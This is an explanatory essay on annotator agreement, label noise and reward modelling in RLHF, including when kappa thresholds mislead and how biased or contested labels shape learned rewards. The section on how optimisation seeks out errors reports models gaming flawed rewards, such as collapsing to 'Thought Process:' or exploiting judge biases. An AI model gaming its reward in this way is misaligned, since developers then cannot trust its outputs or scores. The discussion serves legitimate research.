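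The square root of kappa overstates the average gap when some responses are harder to judge than others. In the earlier example of annotators who make no errors on clear responses but mislabel 40% of the rest, kappa is 0.52 and its square root is 0.72, but the average gap is 0.60.

The square root of kappa understates the gap in learned reward when a label is rare. On the safety axis, Ana and Ben had a kappa of 0.24, which has a square root of 0.49, but each mislabelled only 5% of responses, so the gap between dangerous and safe responses is 0.90. The developer would still need about four times as many labels, because most of the responses Ana and Ben flagged were safe.

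Kappa also can't show whether the learned reward favors the better responses. Annotators who read a scale upside down and mislabel 75% of responses have a kappa of 0.25, the same as annotators who mislabel 25%. Collecting more labels from the first group would only strengthen the wrong preference. A small set of responses with known answers would reveal the mistake.

### Flipped preferences

Random errors in preference labels shrink the reward gap that a model learns. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, but annotators record the opposite of their preference 30% of the time. A then wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the recorded comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model would learn a reward gap of about 0.66 between the two responses, instead of the 2.2 it would learn from error-free labels.

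The label-swapping experiments by Shen and colleagues show the same effect. Accuracy held up until they had swapped 30% to 40% of the labels. The lowest result at 30% was on a dataset called HH-RLHF, where the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 79% of its best accuracy and the other three models kept 89% to 93%. Predicted probabilities moved towards 50% fastest on HH-RLHF and the LMSYS dataset. The researchers suspect that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to begin with.

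The noise also made the reward models less overconfident. On a third dataset, UltraFeedback, the average difference between predicted probability and actual accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were swapped. But a model that predicted 50% for every pair would have no such error and still be useless, so this isn't a reason to welcome noise.

Smaller reward gaps matter when a developer adds several axes together. Suppose correctness and tone have equal weights, and annotators reverse 30% of their choices on correctness but none on tone. A 90% preference then produces a reward gap of 0.66 on correctness and 2.2 on tone, so a polite wrong answer would score higher than a blunt correct one. The label noise changes the balance of the total reward, though it would do no harm if correctness were used alone. Giving correctness 3.3 times the weight could restore the balance, but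 would also magnify any mistakes in the correctness reward.

Noise does less damage when one response is clearly better, because a reward model can misjudge a wide gap considerably and still put the right response first. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on the quality lost by choosing the response with the highest learned reward. In general, the limit grows with the cube root of the reward model's squared error. If people nearly always have a clear preference for the best response, it comes close to growing with the squared error itself. For a squared error of 0.001, ignoring constants, the limit is 0.1 in the general case and close to 0.001 when preferences are clear.

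### Why a model can be more accurate than its labels

Suppose 100 responses contain the same factual error, and annotators wrongly mark 25 of them as correct. Because most of the labels are still right, a reward model that can recognise the error can learn to give such responses a low score. If it gives all 100 a low score, all its scores are right, even though only 75 of the labels were.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulated annotators to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Each annotator chose between two labels at random, with a probability that depended on one feature of the item. Two annotators had a kappa of only 0.16 with each other, but a model trained on 1,000 of their labels had a kappa of about 0.35 with them. The earlier formula for annotators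 with different error rates gives a similar value. A perfect model has an error rate of zero, so its kappa with an annotator whose error rate is e is 1 − 2e. Here that equals the square root of 0.16, or 0.40. The simulated result is a little lower partly because the errors clustered on borderline items.

The model's advantage depends on having the information that annotators used. When Richie and colleagues hid a second feature from the model, it could agree with the annotators less than they agreed with each other. The same could happen to a reward model if annotators looked up a citation that the model can't check, because it couldn't distinguish their correct labels from noise.

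Errors in the test labels limit how accurate a model can appear. If its true accuracy is a, it matches a test label either when both are right or when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A perfect model would score 75% against labels with a 25% error rate, while two annotators with that error rate would agree with each other on only 62.5%. For preference labels with 73% agreement, the error rate is about 16% if errors are random, and the highest possible score is 84%. A reward model that scored 80% on such labels would match the correct labels about 94% of the time.

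In practice, it is hard to tell how close a model is to this limit. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studies GoEmotions, a dataset in which annotators named the emotions in short texts. If 60% of annotators would choose "anger" for a text, the best possible prediction is "anger", and it will disagree with a randomly chosen annotator 40% of the time. But GoEmotions has only about 3.4 annotators per text, so any estimate of these percentages is very uncertain. Three matching labels could come from a text on which everyone would agree or one on which a third of people would disagree.

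With seven emotion categories, Inoshita's estimates of the lowest possible error ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. The classifier's error was 39%, so its room for improvement was anywhere from almost none to about 13 percentage points. The only claim that held up under every check was that at least 33% of the classifier's error was unavoidable. With four broad categories, the estimated minimum error was lower, at 23% to 33%, so a better model may not be able to recover all the accuracy lost by using finer labels.

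### When errors follow a pattern

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, compared random labeling errors with errors that follow a simple pattern. They simulated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five true labels, and used eight settings for how strongly the feature predicted the label. They then created 200 sets of imperfect labels, with kappas from 0 to 1, and trained a neural network on 2,000 items. Because the data were simulated, they could test the network on the other 1,000 items against both the imperfect labels and the true ones.

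When the simulated annotators made random errors, the network was more accurate on the true labels than on the imperfect ones. It could ignore the errors even at very low values of kappa, because there was no pattern in them to learn. An ordinary test, which scores the network against the imperfect labels, would therefore have understated its accuracy.

The result reversed when annotators overused the rarest label. The network learned to overuse it too, and because the test labels contained the same mistake, repeating it counted as correct. Below a threshold value of kappa, the network's measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy. The threshold was about 0.55 when the feature predicted the label very strongly. When the relationship between feature and label was moderate or strong, the threshold fell in the range that researchers usually tolerate, and when it was weak, the threshold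 could be above 0.8.

Therefore no single kappa threshold separates safe labels from unsafe ones. In these simulations, labels with random errors were usable at kappas far below 0.67, while labels with systematic errors could be misleading even above 0.8. Changing the size of the dataset made little difference, so collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items where two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. If Ana often chooses "rude" where Ben chooses "preachy", the disagreement has a pattern. This test needs at least three labels, since annotators who disagree on a yes-or-no question always give opposite answers. For a yes-or-no question, a developer could check whether features of the response, such as length or formatting, predict which annotator says yes. Neither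 check would find a mistake that all the annotators make.

### Reinforcement learning with noisy rewards

Many recent experiments on noisy rewards use an automatic check instead of human labels, such as comparing the answer to a maths problem with an answer key. Researchers can then add a known amount of error to an otherwise reliable reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such rewards. Much of the theory uses a quantity called J:

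J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

If both kinds of error are equally common, J is 1 − 2e, the same gap as before.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed how J affects training with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On average, correct responses receive a reward J higher than incorrect ones. If J is positive, correct responses become more common until they dominate. If it is zero, training drifts, and if it is negative, the model gets steadily worse. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with corrupted rewards, the change from improvement to decline came at J = 0, as predicted.

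In this theory, random noise only slows learning, but real training runs end before a slower model catches up. Gupta and Joshi report final scores in the Python experiment of 20.8 with clean rewards and about 15 with J at 0.3. Accepting wrong answers did slightly more damage than rejecting correct ones.

Other experiments in their review show how much the type of error matters:

| Error in the reward | Result |
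|---|---|
| Flipped rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards |
| Flipped rewards on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Training collapsed |
| Flipped rewards on 10% of individual responses | Loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points |
| Wrong answers accepted if they begin with "Certainly" | Accuracy stalled at 64.3% |
| Wrong answers accepted if they contain "python" | 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for clean rewards |

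Two annotators who each made random errors on 40% of items would have a kappa of only 0.04. The first result therefore counts against a gate, but perhaps less strongly than it seems to, because Qwen models may be a poor test of noisy rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same maths test with entirely random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

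*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar split with non-random errors. The researchers replaced correct answers with each model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems even when almost all the answers were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had learned the wrong answers.

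Testing the fourth premise requires comparing training on a bad label with leaving it out, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes that comparison. A model trained with its own wrong answers as labels did worse than a model rewarded only for using the right answer format, so leaving correctness out of the reward was better than including labels that were all wrong. Smaller amounts of the same error did much less damage, with an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong. An agreement gate might not have caught even the worst case, because annotators who all make the model's typical mistakes would agree with each other.

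If errors are random, a developer can also correct for them instead of dropping the axis. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adjusts training for the rates at which a reward accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. With light noise, a small Llama model trained this way outperformed one trained on clean rewards. A developer could estimate the error rates by checking a sample of labels against trusted answers. However, Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed on models' own wrong answers, even with the true error rate. They found no test of either correction on errors that a model can learn to exploit.

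### How optimisation seeks out errors

If a reward model overrates some kind of response, reinforcement learning produces more of that kind. A mistake that affected few of the labelled responses can then affect most of the new ones.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged answers to medical questions against rubric criteria. As training went on, the judge's error rate among newly credited criteria grew from 39% to 65%. This did not happen with a stronger judge. In another experiment, phrases that introduce reasoning easily fooled a judge, and 94% of the trained model's responses became the words "Thought Process:".

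The initial error rate does not reliably predict this danger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a reward that accepted numerical answers close to the correct one. When the researchers changed it to accept wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, the reward accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. But training went worse, probably because the errors now pushed the model in one direction.

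A model can exploit a mistake in its reward only if it sometimes produces the response that triggers the mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave a judge eight biases, models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never found the other two. Models also didn't exploit a reward that accepted a trigger phrase only half the time, because the phrase didn't raise the reward enough.

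Random errors in human labels differ slightly from random errors in an automatic check. In many of these experiments, the noise changes from one response to the next, so a model can't learn to trigger it. A trained reward model, however, gives the same response the same score every time. If it was trained on too few labels to average out their errors, it has a fixed set of mistakes that optimisation can find. Extra labels therefore leave fewer mistakes to exploit, as well as speeding up learning.

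### A shared taste for length

Suppose three groups of annotators label the same pairs of responses. The responses in each pair differ in quality and length, and the better one is longer in half of the pairs. The first group makes random errors, the second mildly prefers longer responses, and the third strongly prefers them. A Bradley-Terry reward model then learns how much reward to add for quality and how much for length.

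| | Random errors | Mild taste for length | Strong taste for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices when the better response is longer | 16% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong choices when the better response is shorter | 16% | 35% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Reward for being better | 1.66 | 1.78 | 0.37 |
| Reward for being longer | 0 | 1.16 | 2.57 |

Annotators with a mild preference for length choose a better and longer response 95% of the time, so the rewards for quality and length must add up to ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. They choose a better but shorter response 65% of the time, so the reward for quality minus the reward for length must be ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62. The reward is therefore 1.78 for quality and 1.16 for length.

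The first two groups have almost the same kappa, and both reward models rank every pair correctly because they give quality more weight than length. A developer who checked agreement and accuracy would see no reason to prefer either. But during reinforcement learning, the model being trained can write much longer responses than any in the labelled pairs. The first reward model gives no reward for extra length, but if the second adds another 1.16 for each further increase, a worse response that is two steps longer gains 2.33 and scores higher than a better one.

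The third group has the highest kappa and is the only one to pass a threshold of 0.6. Its annotators agree so often because they nearly always choose the longer response. Filtering labels by this threshold would therefore keep those that produce the worst reward and reject the only unbiased ones.

More labels wouldn't help, since they would only measure the annotators' preference for longer responses more precisely. A developer who suspected the problem could include length as a separate term in the reward model and remove that term before reinforcement learning. This works here because length and quality are unrelated in the labelled pairs. If better responses were nearly always longer, the developer couldn't tell from the labels whether annotators preferred quality or length.

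### When finer grades help

Random errors usually matter less than patterned ones, so a developer might accept lower agreement in exchange for more detailed labels. Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to do so. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A. If a vote counts as 1 for A and 0 for B, it averages 0.8 with a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also answer "same", which counts as 0.5, and 60% choose A while 40% choose "same", the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06. A developer then needs fewer than half as many labels to estimate the preference with the same precision.

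The argument holds only if the grades are right on average. If tired annotators chose "same" to save effort, the average would move towards 0.5 and the advantage could disappear. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators what each grade means, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

Their experiments support the theory under favourable conditions. The researchers took the true preferences from a reward model with 27 billion parameters and converted them into labels with two, three or five grades. They then trained two smaller reward models and tested them on a different benchmark.

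| Accuracy on the new benchmark | Two grades | Three grades | Five grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 76.7% | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 82.4% | 85.8% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a third grade. On data similar to the training set, using five grades improved accuracy by less than half a point. The grades were right on average by design, so the experiment shows the value of accurate grades but not whether people can provide them.

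*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses human grades from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which record preferences on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Its method learns the reward gap that corresponds to each grade instead of fixing it in advance. With Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, the resulting model made 282 errors on a benchmark, while a standard model that ignored the strength of preferences made 433. This is the best direct evidence that human grades can improve a reward model, though it comes from one base model and one dataset. The method had the highest average score in 7 of 12 comparisons with other methods that use the grades.

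The average wrong margin, the amount by which the worse response outscored the better one, also reportedly fell by 87%. This figure is harder to interpret because the two models may use different reward scales. Dividing every reward by ten would shrink the margins by 90% without correcting any errors.

Afsharrad and colleagues then damaged the labels in two ways. In the first test, they moved grades up or down by one point at random. In the second, they replaced grades with random ones.

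| Share of labels changed | Score after one-point shifts | Score after random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| All | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Two annotators who shifted every grade in this way would match on only half of the pairs, yet labels shifted this way trained the reward model as well as the originals did. A one-point shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference. The test therefore supports giving partial credit for small mismatches, as weighted kappa does. The researchers call these shifts systematic, but the shifts were equally likely to go up or down, so the test doesn't show what would happen if annotators all shifted their grades in the same direction for a certain kind of response.

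Extra grades add information if annotators tend to choose stronger grades for pairs with larger differences in quality, even if they often disagree by a point. If annotators choose between "slightly better" and "much better" at random, the grades add only noise, and merging them loses nothing. The grades can do harm if the choice depends on something other than quality. Suppose Ben uses "much better" more freely than Ana and labels most of the coding prompts. The reward model would then learn larger gaps for code than for other tasks, even though the differences in quality are the same.

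A developer can test whether the grades help by shuffling them among the pairs, without changing which response won, then training a second reward model on the shuffled grades. If the model trained on the real grades is no more accurate on new pairs, the developer can merge the grades, even if annotators agreed on them.

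## When disagreement is not error and agreement is not correctness

The second premise of the argument for a gate, that labels annotators can't reproduce contain little information about the response, is true when annotators don't read the responses. It can be false when annotators read carefully but want different things, because each label may still show how well a response suits one kind of person.

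### Four sources of disagreement

When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one response listed factors to consider for 356 words, and another answered in 53 words that it depends on the person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give this as an example of a pair on which annotators disagreed. At least four things could explain such a disagreement:

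| Source | What could have happened | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An annotator chose without reading | Remove the labels or the annotator |
| Unclear instructions | One annotator took "better" to mean more complete, and another took it to mean more direct | Rewrite the instructions |
| Borderline item | An annotator found the responses about equally good and could have chosen either | Allow ties or collect more labels |
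| Different values | One annotator wants detail, another wants brevity, and both understood the question | Decide whose preference should count |

Kappa alone doesn't show which remedy is right. Removing annotators would be a mistake if the instructions caused the disagreement, and rewriting the instructions won't make people who like detail prefer brevity.

Zhang and colleagues studied the individual labels behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators favoured opposite responses, at least one of them strongly, on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Quadratically weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and noted likely causes, often several per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while factual or other errors in a response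 were a factor in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreements came from personal preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. Careless annotators also see pairs that differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't prove that anyone chose by length. The causes were also hard to label. When three of the researchers independently assigned causes to the same pairs, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, just short of the usual threshold.

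### Two stable groups with a kappa of zero

Suppose half of a large pool of annotators prefers short answers and the other half prefers detailed ones. Each pair they compare contains one short and one detailed answer, both correct, in random order. Each annotator chooses the kind they prefer 95% of the time and picks the other by mistake 5% of the time.

1. Two annotators with the same taste match if neither slips or both do, so Po = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.81.
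2. Two annotators with opposite tastes match only if exactly one of them slips, so Po = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 and kappa is −0.81.
3. If the developer sends each pair of answers to two annotators chosen at random, they share a taste half of the time. Overall, Po = 0.5 and kappa is 0.

Annotators who tossed coins would also have a kappa of 0. Yet a developer who knew each annotator's taste could predict 95% of the labels in this example, while predicting the coin tosses no better than chance.

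Kappa can be low even when the groups are unequal in size. If only one annotator in five prefers detail, kappa is 0.29. It reaches 0.6 only when the minority is about 7% of the pool, so a threshold of 0.6 would admit this axis only if almost all annotators had the same preference.

### Labelling the same response twice

A developer can learn more by asking annotators to relabel some items after a delay. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* compares this to asking people twice for their favourite ice cream flavour. Each person should give the same answer both times, even if other people name different flavours.

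 That 2021 paper adds that its authors knew of no earlier work on hate speech that had checked whether annotators agreed with themselves.

Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, propose reading the two kinds of agreement together. If annotators disagree with each other but repeat their own labels, they probably hold different and possibly equally valid views. If they do neither, the items are ambiguous or the work is poor. Adding agreement within groups separates the sources further:

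| Source | Same annotator, twice | Two annotators in the same group | Annotators in different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Low, even on easy items | Low | Low |
| Borderline items | Low on those items, high on easy ones | Low on those items, high on easy ones | Low on those items, high on easy ones |
| Unclear instructions | High, if each annotator settles on one reading | High only if the group shares a reading | Low if the groups read the instructions differently |
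| Different values | High | High | Low |

Easy items with known answers distinguish carelessness from borderline cases. Borderline cases are probably one reason people in the three-day repeat test repeated their "slightly" better choices less often than their "much" better ones.

Unclear instructions and different values are harder to tell apart, because two groups that each apply their own reading consistently will pass every consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators or testing whether groups respond differently to the same item. A developer could also reword the question and have both groups label the items again. If the groups now agree, the wording probably caused the disagreement.

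The relevant groups may not be demographic. Xu and Jurgens (2026) report in *Beyond Consensus* that gender, race and politics are linked to judgements of toxicity but don't consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks. Moral values predict judgements of offensiveness better than geography or cultural background does. A developer could instead group annotators by their labels on half of the items, then measure agreement within each group on the other half. If the developer used the same items for both steps, they would find groups even among annotators who had labelled at random.

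Researchers rarely measure self-agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported it among more than 80,000 in the main computational linguistics archive, although it would have been irrelevant to many of the 80,000. Annotators who relabel items while they still remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are. Two of the 56 papers tested different delays between the first and second labels, and both found that consistency fell as the delay grew.

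Xu and Jurgens report that annotators in later experiments on four language tasks gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. On a balanced yes-or-no axis, that would be a self-agreement kappa of 0.5. Two people with identical views and the same rate of slips would also reach only 0.5 with each other, so a threshold of 0.6 would require them to agree with each other more than either agrees with themselves.

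Dividing the kappa between annotators by their self-agreement kappa corrects for annotators' inconsistency, much as normalised cross-kappa does for two groups. If kappa is 0.45 between annotators and 0.5 for self-agreement, the ratio is 0.9, and most of the disagreement comes from inconsistency. If self-agreement is still 0.5 but kappa between annotators is only 0.10, the ratio is 0.2, and their stable views differ. The calculation assumes that an annotator's slips on the two occasions are independent.

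For this test, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to catch someone who is guessing but not to rank careful annotators. An annotator who gave the same label on 16 of 20 repeats would have a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 98% for their rate of self-agreement.

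### What a consistency filter changed

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where an annotator gave identical responses scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these, including the "Hello" exchange, gave the annotator no basis for a real preference. In another 14, the annotator could reasonably have judged the response in more than one way. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

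In PluriHarms, wording had a large effect on ratings. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request phrased in more technical language. When annotators rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, their scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

The researchers then tested what would happen if a developer kept only the more consistent annotators. They sorted the prompts into themes of harm and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator:

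inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected from a random set of the same annotator's ratings

The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they report that the label changed for 17 prompts when they kept only the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they kept only the less consistent half.

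The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the labels too permissive. But the ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so it doesn't test whether an annotator would rate the same prompt the same way twice. An annotator who gives a mild insult 20 and a detailed death threat 95 may have a high ratio for good reason. Someone who gives both 95 will tend to have a low ratio and a high average. The filter could therefore have selected stricter annotators rather than more careful ones.

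Either way, a developer who applied this filter to a safety axis would make the reward stricter, perhaps without meaning to. Screening annotators by background wouldn't replace the filter, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were.

### Whose judgement the label should record

The right response to disagreement also depends on why the developer is asking. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designer's own judgement to cases the designer has no time to consider, provide evidence, or hold authority to decide what the model should do. Evidence can concern a fact or the views of a community, and kappa has a different use in each case:

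| Role of the annotators | Example | What disagreement means | Is a minimum kappa suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designer's judgement | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Someone has misread what the designer wants | Yes, along with a comparison with the designer's own labels |
| Give evidence of a fact | Is this dose of medication correct? | Someone is wrong | Yes |
| Give evidence of a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat words from popular songs? | The community may be divided | No |
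| Decide with authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | People entitled to decide disagree | No |

OpenAI treated InstructGPT's annotators as an extension of its researchers and tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic, in a 2022 project that Coyne classes as evidence, mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The same low kappa would have been a fault in OpenAI's project but partly expected in Anthropic's.

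Instructions often leave unclear whose standards annotators should apply. Coyne points out that OpenAI told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. Annotators who guess differently will disagree even if they have the same values. Questions that name the standard, such as "Which response best fits company policy?" or "Would most people find this offensive?", leave less room for guessing.

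According to Coyne, annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to let them decide. An ordinary pool of contractors meets neither condition. A developer who recruited a representative panel and then dropped every axis on which its members disagreed would defeat the purpose of recruiting it.

Kappa can still be useful as a description in such cases. If a representative panel has a kappa near zero but each member gives the same labels when asked again, the developer has learned that the public is divided. A developer who required a minimum kappa would discard that finding.

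### Contested values and a single reward

A gate therefore tends to remove the axes where people's values differ, such as offensiveness or political balance, and to keep those where nearly everyone agrees. Removing an axis doesn't make the trained model neutral on that axis. If a developer drops the axis for length, the model's earlier training and the remaining axes still determine how long its answers are.

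A defender of the gate can reply that keeping the axis also favours one group of annotators. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, with the same 5% rate of slips. Short answers win 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model learns a reward gap of ln(0.59 / 0.41) = 0.36 in their favour. Reinforcement learning then keeps making short answers more common instead of stopping at 59%, and people who want detail rarely get it, unless another axis or the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this.

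Zhang and colleagues found that reward models give two responses almost as large a gap in reward when annotators disagree about which is better as when they agree. They trained one model on averaged scores from HelpSteer2, which uses a five-point scale. Its average gap was 1.57 for pairs on which annotators agreed, and 1.34 for pairs on which some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Training reward models on every annotator's label instead of a single combined label didn't solve the problem.

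One alternative to dropping or averaging the axis is to train a separate reward model for each group. In the example, each group's model would learn a gap of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 in favour of the answers that group prefers. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to train such a model for a minority. The method keeps only the pairs on which the minority's label contradicts a general reward model, and weights them by the general model's scores.

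Selecting labels this way also keeps mistakes. Suppose a group labels 1,000 pairs, truly differs from the general model on 100, and mislabels 5% of all pairs at random. The developer would keep 95 real differences and 45 mistakes, so almost a third of the training labels would be wrong. If the same annotators labelled those 140 pairs again and the developer kept only the labels that matched the first round, about 90 real differences and two mistakes would remain.

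Another option is a separate reward signal for each person. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people whether an agent picking apples in a simple grid world was behaving respectfully, and nine people what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. A language model discussed each person's reasons with them, then used the conversation to judge new cases on their behalf. It was 9% to 12% more accurate than a version that skipped the discussion. The participants all came from one university, and the method requires a conversation with every user.

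Personal rewards suit matters such as response length, where the user bears the consequences, but they are less suitable for harmful requests, such as help with a threat, where someone else would be hurt.

A developer can also train a reward model to predict a distribution of scores instead of one number. A wide distribution signals that people are likely to disagree. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to separate pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, and scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The trained model could then ask users what they want when opinions differ. But a distribution only shows where people disagree, so the developer still has to choose a rule for resolving the conflict.

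Huang, Zong and colleagues take the opposite approach in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They estimate how reliable each annotator is, infer one true label per pair, and give more weight to pairs with high consensus. Their method outperformed widely used alternatives on alignment benchmarks. It makes sense when annotators judge facts or stand in for a designer. But when a minority has stable, different tastes on some axis, inferring one true label treats those tastes as errors.

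### High agreement on the wrong quality

Annotators can also agree closely on labels that don't measure what they are meant to. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television shows by level of violence. The researchers focused on high agreement and achieved it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. That grouping might make sense as a measure of how often people get hurt on screen, but few viewers would accept it as a measure of violence.

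Kraus and Kroll advise against defining a subjective quality exhaustively, because rigid rules replace the ordinary understanding the researcher wanted to capture. Following this advice may lower kappa, since reasonable people apply a word like "violent" differently.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer rules bring judges' scores closer to people's. Five language models from three companies judged news summaries from the SummEval dataset on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, also split the scoring rubric into clauses and rewrote the ones the judges had disagreed on most in a trial on separate items. It saw no human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of the other clauses.

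Before the evaluation, the researchers fixed their hypotheses, measures and tests in a version-controlled file rather than an outside registry. They would count a rise in Krippendorff's alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. They measured agreement with human experts by Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

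| Rubric for SummEval | Alpha between the judges | Tau with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

The original rubric would have failed a threshold of 0.6 and the rewritten one would have passed, but agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.037 to 0.021, which leaves room for a small gain or loss. On two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of general chat, the procedure produced no rise in alpha that met the researchers' criteria. The rewritten clauses affected only 15% of the judgements on the medical data.

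Han and Kim suggest this happened because the model that rewrote the ambiguous clauses had no information about how the experts had understood them. Disagreement between the judges showed only which clauses were ambiguous, so the model could settle on a reading that every judge followed but the experts didn't share. The experts are also only one panel, and another might have rated the summaries differently.

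### Rewriting guidelines until kappa passes

The same thing could happen with human annotators, although the study tested only language models, which may share errors that people don't make. Suppose a developer wants to reward warmth, but annotators reach a kappa of only 0.35. The developer changes the guideline to "Mark a response as warm if it contains an expression of sympathy", and kappa rises to 0.9.

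If half of the responses are truly warm and the original errors were random, the old labels gave warm responses an average advantage of √0.35 = 0.59. Now suppose that 70% of warm responses and 30% of cold ones contain an expression of sympathy. The new labels then give warm responses an average advantage of 0.4 × √0.9 = 0.38. The old labels therefore measured warmth better, even though they were less reliable. A model trained on the new labels would learn to use expressions of sympathy such as "I'm sorry to hear that".

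The developer can check the new guideline against the old labels. The average of ten old labels per response would have a reliability of 0.84 by the Spearman-Brown formula. If the new guideline measured the same quality, its labels should correlate with that average at about √(0.9 × 0.84) = 0.87. Labels made under the sympathy rule would correlate with it at only about 0.35.

This check assumes that the original annotators understood warmth correctly on average. If they fell into two groups with different ideas of it, their average rating would match neither idea. A developer whose annotators represent the company can choose one idea and write it into the guideline. But if the annotators were supposed to represent the public, this would raise kappa by overruling one of the groups.

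## What a language model can show about human labels

Collecting more human labels is slow and expensive, especially from experts. A language model can relabel a large dataset at much lower cost. In a language-model audit, a developer relabels human-labelled items with a model and looks for labels, or whole axes, on which the model and the annotators differ. A difference doesn't show who is right, but experts can use the differences to decide which labels to review first.

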